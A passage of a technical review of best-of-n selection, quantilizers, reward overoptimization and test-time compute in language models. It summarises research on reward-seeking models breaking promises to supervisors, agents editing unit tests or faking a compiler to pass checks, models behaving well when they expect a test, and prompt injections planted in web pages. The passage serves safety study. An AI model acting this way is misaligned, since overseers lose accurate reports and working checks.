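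Some of the selected solutions exploited the reward model by ending in repetitive steps that added no information, or by consisting of only one or two steps. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps further before it scores each candidate, generally did worst for the compute it used, although its scores should have been more accurate. This suggests overoptimization. On easy problems the base policy is usually right already, so a stronger search can improve the results only slightly and has more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

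Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling by pass@k, the chance that at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark. A positive number means beam search did better.

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
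|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome-trained, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search had a compute advantage in this comparison because it drew eight candidates per step for every solution it finished, and so generated about eight times as many tokens. But pass@k puts beam search at a disadvantage, because beam search's solutions often share their early steps. One early mistake can spoil many of them, so some of the gap would appear even without overoptimization.

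Two other results point more directly to the scorer as the cause of failure. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome-trained scorer, the search at some step drew one or more partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, and discarded them all. Yu, Li and Wang also drew more candidates per step while keeping the number of survivors at eight. This should help if the scorer is reliable, but it did not improve pass@k and sometimes lowered it.

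The quality of the scorer matters a great deal. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that generated it, and the other was a process reward model. In the widest search, the program kept four partial solutions and drew four continuations of each.

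| Model | Accuracy without search | Change with perplexity | Change with process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The Llama loss could be due to chance, because its standard error rose to 3.4 points in the widest search. The gains with the process reward model are clearer, but a search over 16 candidates per step is too small to show where they would stop.

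Dalal and colleagues also propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. They assume that one candidate is right, that its quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and that the scores have independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The limit is then

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The limit is roughly the number of candidates at which the best-scoring wrong one outscores the right one on average. Dalal and colleagues conclude that a search beyond this limit is likely to do worse than no search, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If $\Delta = \sigma$, the limit is about 2.6 candidates, yet with 16 candidates the scorer would still pick the right one about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Independent noise reduces the benefit of selection without making it harmful. If the losses with perplexity are real,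 they probably come from errors that favour bad steps. Kang and colleagues had already found that a model's average log-probability, which ranks answers the same way as perplexity, favours repetitive text.

Other results show that the benefit of a wider search depends on the scorer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which tree search beat reranking only if the reward model was at least 90% accurate. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a beam search kept four partial solutions and drew up to 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations, a 4-billion-parameter scorer trained on both step labels and final outcomes beat one trained only on outcomes by 4.9% on two mathematics benchmarks. A scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with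 the number of continuations.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that, across eight open models, accuracy stayed flat or fell as beam size increased. The search ranked partial answers by the model's own probabilities, so the result isn't evidence of reward overoptimization, but it does show that more search can hurt accuracy even when no reward model is involved.

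One response is to rely less on the reward model. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a variant of beam search that estimates from samples how likely the base policy is to take each step, and returns the most probable of the surviving solutions. The variant's guarantee doesn't depend on a reward model's accuracy, but like majority voting, it fails if a wrong solution is the most probable one.

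### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation moves the extra computation of best-of-n into training. A developer trains the model so that a single answer has the same distribution as the best of n answers from the original model. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives a practical reason to do this, since a live voice system can't wait for several complete candidates before it starts to speak.

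The simplest method is to run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning answers. With unlimited data, the fine-tuned model would reproduce best-of-n exactly. However, *BoNBoN* (Gui et al.) found that fine-tuning on the best of eight answers barely improved a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

They therefore also used the worst of the eight. For best-of-n without ties, the log-likelihood ratio between the best and worst answers should rise by an average of

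$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is about 18 nats for $n = 8$. A second training objective pushes the model towards this value. On its own it had an unwanted effect, because a model can meet the target by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and much of it went to very long answers. BoNBoN combines the two objectives, and the resulting models achieved high win rates with little change in length. Two standard methods of preference training nearly doubled the average length at comparable win rates.

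In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning instead. Their reward is based on the logarithm of an answer's percentile, and best-of-n is the optimal policy for this reward under a KL penalty. They estimated the percentile by comparing the answer with a sample of base-policy answers, and about 200 were enough in their tests. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, their method came closer to best-of-n than three other training methods, including BoNBoN. Actual best-of-n still had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

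*BOND* combines training on the winners with reinforcement learning on the percentile. Its practical version, J-BOND, only ever imitates best-of-2, but it does so repeatedly:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the current model and two from an "anchor", which starts as a copy of the original model.
2. Train the current model towards the better of the two anchor answers.
3. Penalize the current model's own answer if it scores below both anchor answers.
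4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the current model, and repeat.

When Google DeepMind researchers used J-BOND on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the reward kept rising during training and the KL divergence from the original model grew steadily. The researchers present not having to choose n in advance as an advantage, but it also means that the strength of selection depends on when training stops.

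### Repeated rounds

If the ranking of answers stays fixed and each round of imitation is perfect, $r$ rounds of best-of-$n$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^r$. After one round, the chance that an answer is at or below percentile $u$ of the original base policy is $u^n$. The second round takes the highest-ranked of $n$ such answers, so the chance becomes $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$, and after $r$ rounds it is $u^{n^r}$. *BOND* uses this identity to justify its small steps.

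Five rounds with $n = 8$ therefore equal best-of-32,768. Training needs only 40 samples per prompt, and the final model writes a single answer. Suppose 0.1% of the original model's answers exploit an error that puts them at the top of the ranking:

| Rounds | Equivalent best-of-n | Share of exploiting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 512 | 40% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 98% |
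| 5 | 32,768 | about 100% |

A developer who compares each model only with the previous one will underestimate the total change. Each round's model has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the one before it, which adds up to 6.0 nats over five rounds, but the final model's divergence from the original is 9.4 nats. The totals differ because KL divergences measured against different models don't simply add up. Multiplying the caps from each round does give a correct bound on the total change.

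One way to limit the growth is to pull every round back towards the original model. Suppose each new model is a weighted geometric average of best-of-2 from the current model, with weight 0.4, and the original model, with weight 0.6. Repeated rounds then converge to best-of-3. With equal weights there is no limit, but the equivalent n grows by only 0.5 per round instead of doubling. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves that repeated best-of-n under more general preferences, which needn't form a single ranking, converges to the solution of a game in which each of two policies is rewarded for a high win rate against the other.

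Imperfect imitation can make the result weaker or stronger than $n^r$ suggests. If the model learns only part of the change, as with plain fine-tuning on winners, the equivalent n is lower. But training does not enforce the cap, and even a model with a tiny KL divergence from best-of-n can make a rare disaster far more likely. Small errors can also compound over rounds. If training makes some answers twice as likely as best-of-8 would, and the same answers gain in every round, their probability can grow by a factor of $16^5$, about a million, after five rounds, instead of $8^5$, or 32,768.

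It is hard to check afterwards how far training has gone. When the same reward model makes the comparisons, a model equivalent to best-of-n loses to a fresh answer from the original model once in $n + 1$ comparisons on average. Telling best-of-1,000 from best-of-32,768 therefore takes thousands of comparisons, and these measure only average behaviour, not the cap.

Retraining the reward model between rounds changes which answers become more likely. The rounds no longer combine into best-of-$n^r$, but with perfect imitation an answer's probability can still grow by a factor of at most $n^r$, because each round multiplies it by at most $n$ under any ranking. An answer gets the full increase only if every version of the reward model ranks it at the top. In the example, if people notice the exploit after the first round and the new reward model scores those answers like any others, their share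 stays at 0.8%. If the new reward model ranks them last, one more round nearly eliminates them. Retraining can also introduce new errors, and it helps only if the new labels cover the answers that the current model produces. The *BOND* experiments kept the same reward model throughout.

Selection at deployment multiplies the cap again. If a developer takes the model from five perfect rounds of best-of-8 and runs best-of-4 on each of ten segments, the cap relative to the original model is about 34 billion, and the model generates four answers' worth of text per question.

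## What the safety guarantee assumes about the base model

A likelihood-ratio cap limits how far selection can move a system away from its base policy, so it keeps the system safe only if the base policy was safe to begin with. The full safety argument for best-of-n has five premises:

1. The base policy seldom causes serious harm.
2. The number of samples $n$ is small compared with $1/p$, where $p$ is the base policy's chance of a disaster per answer.
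3. The harm from separate answers simply adds up.
4. Each candidate is an ordinary draw from the base policy.
5. Useful answers are common enough for $n$ draws to find one.

The first four make best-of-n safe, and the fifth makes it worth using.

### Harm over a million queries

The table shows the chance of at least one disaster in a million queries in the worst case, where the reward model ranks disastrous answers above all others.

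| Base chance of disaster per answer | Base policy | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | about 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.01% | 1% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

In the first row, $n = 100$ is small compared with a million, so the risk from a single query is low. Over a million queries, though, best-of-100 would cause about 100 disasters. The product of $n$, $p$ and the number of queries has to be small, so a developer who accepts a 1% risk over those million queries needs a base rate of one in 10 billion.

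A rate that low is hard to confirm. Best-of-100 draws 100 million answers over the million queries, and in the worst case any disaster among them reaches a user. If a developer first draws 100 million test answers and finds no disasters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number in deployment is still about three. Lowering that limit to 0.01 would require 30 billion test answers with no disasters, and a reliable way to recognize one.

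The developer can also test the reward model. If it ranks disastrous answers low, selection makes them rarer than under the base policy. A few hundred handwritten examples may be enough to check this for a known kind of disaster. The cap is most valuable for the kinds nobody thought of, where the developer has to rely on the base rate being low.

### When the guarantee favours selection

Carey states the first premise as a condition on the people whose behaviour the system imitates. A teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should still get it right in the demonstrations. For instance, someone who writes example answers for a chatbot may never mention passwords in the instructions, but doesn't leak any in the answers. Carey calls demonstrations $k$-adequate if the harm that the proxy reward misses averages at most $k$.

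Under best-of-n, that harm can grow to $nk$, while the proxy reward grows more and more slowly as $n$ increases, so the guaranteed true reward has a peak. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve and $k$ is 0.01 standard deviations, the peak is at about $n = 40$, where selection gains 2.16 standard deviations and loses at most 0.40. With $k = 0.1$, the peak is at $n = 6$. If $k$ is above about 0.56, the guarantee is highest at $n = 1$, so a cautious developer wouldn't select at all.

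Quantilizing can also be the wrong tool when the possible harm is limited. Carey proved that if the proxy can overrate an action by at most $c$ but can underrate it by any amount, either pure maximization or pure imitation has the best guarantee. Suppose the best action has a proxy reward of 10, a quantilizer averages 8, the base policy averages 4, and $k = 0.5$. The guaranteed true rewards are:

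| | Maximizer | Quantilizer | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating of at most 3 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Overrating of at most 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

The full error $c$ applies to the quantilizer as it does to the maximizer, and the quantilizer starts from a lower proxy reward. Its $k/q$ bound doesn't apply here, because the proxy may underrate actions without limit.

A shortage of data may partly explain why Carey's quantilizers did less well against imitation than against the maximizers. At $q = 0.01$, the top fraction is about four of the 380 pinball demonstrations, compared with 38 runs for the hopping robot, where quantilizing did best.

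### Harm from combinations of answers

Adding up harm over queries works only if each answer causes harm on its own. Suppose a user loses their savings only after five answers in a row that each nudge them towards a bad investment, and the base policy gives such a nudge 10% of the time. The base policy gives all five nudges in one of every 100,000 conversations. If the reward model scores the nudges above other answers, best-of-100 gives all five in 99.99% of conversations. The caps multiply across answers, just as they multiply across steps when selection is applied at every step within one answer.

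One remedy is to treat the whole conversation as a single choice. Carey does this for tasks with many steps by defining an "action" as the agent's policy for an entire episode. But a program can't draw 100 complete conversations with a real user and keep the best one. It can use a smaller $n$ for each answer instead. Best-of-2 has a cap of 32 over five answers, and in the investment example it raises the risk to about one in 4,000.

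The base policy's low rate of harm must also hold in the situations that selection creates. After several selected answers, a conversation may reach a point that the base policy would rarely reach without selection, and tests on ordinary conversations provide little evidence about how the policy behaves there.

### What independence contributes

The guarantee holds even if the draws depend on each other, as long as each draw, taken alone, follows the base policy's distribution. This is because the chance that at least one of $n$ draws is a disaster never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. For example, if all 100 draws were copies of one answer, best-of-100 would be exactly as safe and as useful as the base policy.

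Feedback between attempts breaks the guarantee. If a program shows the model its earlier answers with their scores and prompts it for a better one, the later answers no longer follow the base policy's distribution for the original prompt. They may be of a kind that the base policy would almost never have produced from that prompt.

How much best-of-n can raise the risk also depends on how that risk is spread over prompts. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, best-of-100 can raise the rate to one in 10,000. If the risk comes from one prompt in a million that always triggers a disaster, selection can't raise the rate, because the base policy already fails on that prompt every time. But an attacker who finds the prompt can send it repeatedly, so the base rate has to be low on the prompts that people will send, including hostile ones.

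### Useful answers and corrupted rewards

Increasing $n$ makes a good answer more likely but also raises the worst-case risk of a disaster. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one good answer, a program needs about $3/g$ draws, where $g$ is the base policy's chance of a good answer. To keep the worst-case risk per query below 1%, it can make at most $0.01/p$ draws, where $p$ is the base policy's chance of a disaster. A program can meet both conditions only if good answers are at least 300 times as common as disasters. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a million queries raises the required ratio to 300 million.

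*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analysed a similar trade-off for an agent that observes the wrong reward in some states of its environment. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any reward might be wrong, no agent can do well in general, because for every environment there is another that looks the same to the agent but has the opposite true rewards.

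They therefore assume that at most a fraction $\rho$ of states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful. With true rewards between 0 and 1, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states must have a true reward of $\delta$ or more, for every $\delta$. Their quantilizing agent works as follows:

1. Wander until it has visited every state.
2. List the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$.
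3. Pick one of them at random, go there and stay.

In the worst case, every corrupt state is on the list and has a true reward of zero. The average true reward is then at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{1-\delta}\right),$$

which is highest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\rho}$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent picks from roughly the top 3% and falls at most 0.06 short of the best possible average, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything. For evenly spread rewards, this amounts to a likelihood-ratio cap of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, or about 32. A corrupt state costs at most one point here. If it cost 1,000 points, the best cap would be about 32 only if corrupt states were as rare as one in a million.

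Two features of this result don't carry over to language models. The agent learns the rewards by visiting every state, which would be unacceptable if some states were disastrous. It also picks among states, while best-of-n picks among answers. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but one that picks between the two states at random ends up there only half the time. Best-of-n behaves like the first agent. If 99% of the programs that pass a set of tests exploit the same bug in the tests, best-of-n will nearly always return one of them.

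Sampling among high-reward policies can fail because all of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that groups policies by the states where they get their reward, though they consider it unsuitable for practical use. A version for language models would have to group candidates by how they got their scores.

### Text in the voice of a dangerous author

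A base policy that only imitates people, such as a language model trained on internet text, can write like a careful expert or a skilled fraudster. An output with a very high score may be more likely to imitate the fraudster, because a fraudster's main skill is persuading the judge.

Suppose 1% of answers to a hard question resemble the work of a careful expert, and 0.01% resemble the work of a manipulator and score even higher. All other answers score lower than both.

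| $n$ | Returns an expert answer | Returns a manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |

The cap holds in every row, but with no margin, because the manipulative answers rank at the top. Moderate selection still helps considerably. The harder case is a task that no trustworthy author could have done, such as a complete plan for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The expert column is then close to zero at every $n$, and more draws mainly produce answers that only look right. Fine-tuning on good answers makes the manipulative voice rarer, but few developers could measure how often it appears.

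### The bits-of-choice objection

An early critic argued that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a limited output. Picking one of 100 candidates takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information. Up to an additive constant, a quantilizer does as well as a perfect maximizer limited to plans that can be described in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits.

Under a base distribution that favours short descriptions, any plan of $b$ bits has a probability of at least about $2^{-b}$. A quantilizer with a $q$ of about that size must therefore pick a plan that scores at least as well as the best $b$-bit plan. Conversely, a maximizer can generate a fixed list of random plans and give the position of one from the top $2^{-b}$, which takes about $b$ bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's inputs and outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic rejected quantilizers too.

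Each bit in the additive constant doubles the likelihood-ratio cap, so a constant of 20 bits would multiply the cap by about a million. The equivalence also concerns scores on the goal, whereas Taylor's theorem bounds the harm that the goal leaves out. A command that deletes a company's database may be only a few characters long, so a maximizer limited to short outputs could choose it. But if the base policy writes that command once in a billion answers, best-of-100 writes it at most once in 10 million.

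Limiting selection to a few bits doesn't make a system safe. One bit is enough to choose between two options, and one of them could be disastrous. The 6.6 bits of selection in best-of-100 are reassuring only if the 100 candidates come from a safe source.

### Base policies shaped by reinforcement learning

Taylor's example of a safe source was human behaviour, and a model fine-tuned on answers written by people comes fairly close to it. Developers now train their models much further with reinforcement learning before release. When such a model generates the candidates, it is the base policy, and the cap is relative to the behaviour that training produced.

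One possible product is reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's preferences from the developers' by changing what models believed about them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, using thousands of documents in all. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences.

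The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

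They also ran a broader test on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, models sided with the grader more as training continued, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed relatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two, and it may not happen in every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

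The main problem for best-of-n is that unwanted behaviour can be common in the base policy. A cap of $n$ places no limit on anything the base policy does more than $1/n$ of the time. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs, so the cap offers no protection against such actions when $n$ is 3 or more. Only a judge that recognizes the behaviour can help. If a judge always preferred kept promises, best-of-16 would reduce an 87% rate of broken promises to 11%.

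Reward-seeking also makes measurements of $p$ less reliable. A developer estimates the base rate of harm by testing, and a reward-seeking model behaves well in a test if it predicts that the test rewards good behaviour. The gap between 9% and 87% suggests how far off such an estimate could be, although those figures come from separately trained copies.

### Why traits spread in training

Selection changes how common a trait is in a way that biologists describe with the Price equation. Let $s(y)$ measure a trait of an answer, such as how flattering it is, and let $w(y)$ be the factor by which selection changes the answer's probability. Since $w$ averages 1 under the base policy,

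$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w, s).$$

A trait becomes more common if it correlates with high scores, even if the grader doesn't measure it. If flattering answers are correct more often, a grader that checks only correctness will make answers more flattering. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy, keeping the reward fixed and varying only the trait's correlation with quality. Traits became more common when they were positively correlated with the reward and less common when they were negatively correlated.

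The equation also applies to best-of-n, where $w$ never exceeds $n$ and selection happens once. But in reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Suppose a habit appears in one answer in a million and each training step raises its log-odds by 0.01. No single step raises any answer's probability by more than a factor of about 1.01, but the habit appears in 2.2% of answers after 1,000 steps and in 99.8% after 2,000.

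Real training runs follow a similar pattern closely enough to be partly predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how much each part of the reward will rise, based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its later behaviour, but how often a behaviour occurred could change dramatically.

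Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sets out a general method for measuring such pressures. The researchers argue that developers need to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common to design remedies that address the cause. One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The example of the one-in-a-million habit suggests why. If a developer spreads the 2,000 steps over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gains 0.2 in log-odds, while a habit that works on all of them gains 20. A trait that is rare in the base model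 may therefore be common after training.

Even so, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that training will produce reward-seeking motives, partly because some techniques let a model with good motives score nearly as well. In one of these, inoculation prompting, the training prompts request the unwanted behaviour, so the model can comply without learning to behave that way unasked.

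A developer could instead measure the cap relative to an earlier version of the model. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* highlights the model just before heavy reinforcement learning, which is a natural candidate. Both versions supply probabilities, so the developer can compute the likelihood ratio for any answer. But harmless changes of style dominate the ratio, since an average shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. Comparing how often each version produces a particular kind of harm is more useful, but for rare harms that again takes billions of samples.

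## Whether reasoning models' test-time compute is uncontrolled optimization

A reasoning model writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A system built on such a model may also run several attempts at once, or let agents work on a task for hours. These are all uses of test-time compute, and a critic could object to them as follows:

1. Test-time compute is a search for answers that score well.
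2. Imperfect proxies steer the search.
3. No known cap limits how far the search can move from ordinary behaviour.
4. Therefore, scaling up test-time compute scales up overoptimization.

How well the premises hold depends on the use:

| | Parallel samples with selection | One long chain of thought | Agents that try, test and revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a search? | Yes | Sometimes, within the text | Yes |
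| What steers it? | A reward model, judge or set of tests | Habits that training rewarded | Test results, scores and other agents' work |
| Cap relative to one attempt | $n$ | 1, at a fixed setting | None known |

Sriraman and Block call the first use parallel scaling and the second serial scaling. The third premise is false for parallel scaling, because the cap is $n$ whatever the selector does. A cap in the thousands may be too loose to help, but the developer knows its value and can lower it. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the top-scoring answers contain errors. With a sound proof checker, a longer search doesn't make an accepted proof less valid.

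### Search inside a chain of thought

Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The model draws $z$ first and then $y$, so the probability of an answer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The user gets one draw from this distribution, and no program has compared it with other draws. The KL divergence from the model that wrote the answer is therefore zero, and the cap is 1, however long the reasoning is.

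That zero comes from comparing the model with itself. Comparing it with the same model answering immediately can give a very different result. Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers correctly once in 1,000 tries when it answers immediately and 99% of the time when it reasons first, so reasoning makes the right answer 990 times as likely. A program that selected among immediate answers would need about 4,600 samples and a perfect checker to do as well. No theorem rules out reasoning making a harmful answer more likely by the same factor.

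The reasoning can also contain an explicit search. A model might write down 20 plans, criticize each one and choose the best. If the plans were independent draws from its immediate answers, this search could make any plan at most 20 times as likely as it was among those answers. But the model reads its earlier plans as it writes the later ones, so the draws are not independent and the number of plans can't be used as $n$ in this bound.

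The proxy reward shapes a reasoning model's search during reinforcement learning, and no outside score steers the search while the model writes. Sriraman and Block note that this training itself relies on parallel samples to estimate rewards. For a safety case, the base policy is the model at its deployed reasoning setting, so the developer has to measure the rate of harm at that setting. A rate measured with short reasoning may not hold for long reasoning.

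### Accuracy with longer reasoning

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one task, where the correct answer was always 2, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were.

The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways: a controlled version told the model how much to reason, and a natural version drew five answers per question and ranked them by length. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, and it declined in both versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural version. That drop doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more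 on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

These failures show that more computation can hurt, but they are only weak evidence of overoptimization. Nothing was scoring the answers as the model counted fruit, and distraction adequately explains the errors. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning can lower performance on questions that depend on stored knowledge, but this too is only weak evidence of overoptimization. Training can also reverse the trend. In *Incentivizing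 Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's performance collapsed with longer reasoning before it was trained with rewards for good reasoning steps and penalties for needless length. After this training, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1% at about 35 to 40 tokens.

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of safety-related questions and highlighted one because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. In it, the model had to say whether it was willing to be switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the willing answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. OpenAI's o3 moved the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 barely changed. The answers are only statements about a hypothetical case, so they reveal little about what the models would do.

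### Resistance to attacks

More reasoning can also make models safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker controlled and used to try to make the model answer 42. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a different word.

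In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The models had no training against these attacks, and only the amount of reasoning varied. In some cases the success rate rose at first, possibly because a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

The benefit was less reliable when the rule was vague. For requests that might or might not violate a content policy, attackers often found a wording that made an answer look acceptable, and more reasoning didn't stop them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. So longer reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule it already tends to follow. It helps less when the model has to work out what the rule should be, and in that respect a vague policy is like a flawed proxy reward.

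### Gaming the task at low and high effort

The most direct test of this worry holds the model fixed, varies the reasoning effort and counts how often the model exploits a flaw in its instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did this in eight settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the files describing the agent's tasks was empty, and a loose automatic check would accept an invented answer.

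All six models with adjustable effort exploited the flaws more often at high effort than at low effort. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. However, the error bars overlapped for three of the six models, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced the exploits. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models more honest but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less honest. With reasoning switched off, the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often as at any other level.

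Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the effect of effort weakly positive. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect and raised the exploit rate by 32% to 170% in four pairs of open models. Measurements of models' internal activations also give mixed results. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested models that had learned some reward hacking through fine-tuning. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the internal signals associated with reward hacking in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models.

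### Agents that test and revise

An agent that runs its program, reads the failures and tries again gets feedback from a proxy during the search. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect by changing unit tests to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognized them.

Allowing up to ten submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average cheating rate on a set of impossible software tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

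Independent sampling could do worse. If every impossible task had a 33% chance of a cheat, ten independent attempts would include a cheat 98% of the time, and a selector that used the same tests would return it. If a model instead always cheated on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, the rate would stay at 33%. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes, so a known cap doesn't make best-of-ten the safer choice when cheating is already common.

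Letting agents give up had a much larger effect on cheating than limiting their attempts. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied longer searches. Agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates quality.

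The gap didn't disappear as agents took more search steps. For OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, it started small and grew later in the search, and the worst cases often got worse. Of the three strategies Zhao and colleagues compared, keeping the best-scoring version so far produced a flatter typical gap overall, but it had the largest gap with Codex. They call the gap reward hacking, though a good-faith attempt with undiscovered bugs would also produce one. Some cases leave little doubt, such as the 2,900-line "compiler" one agent wrote, which looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

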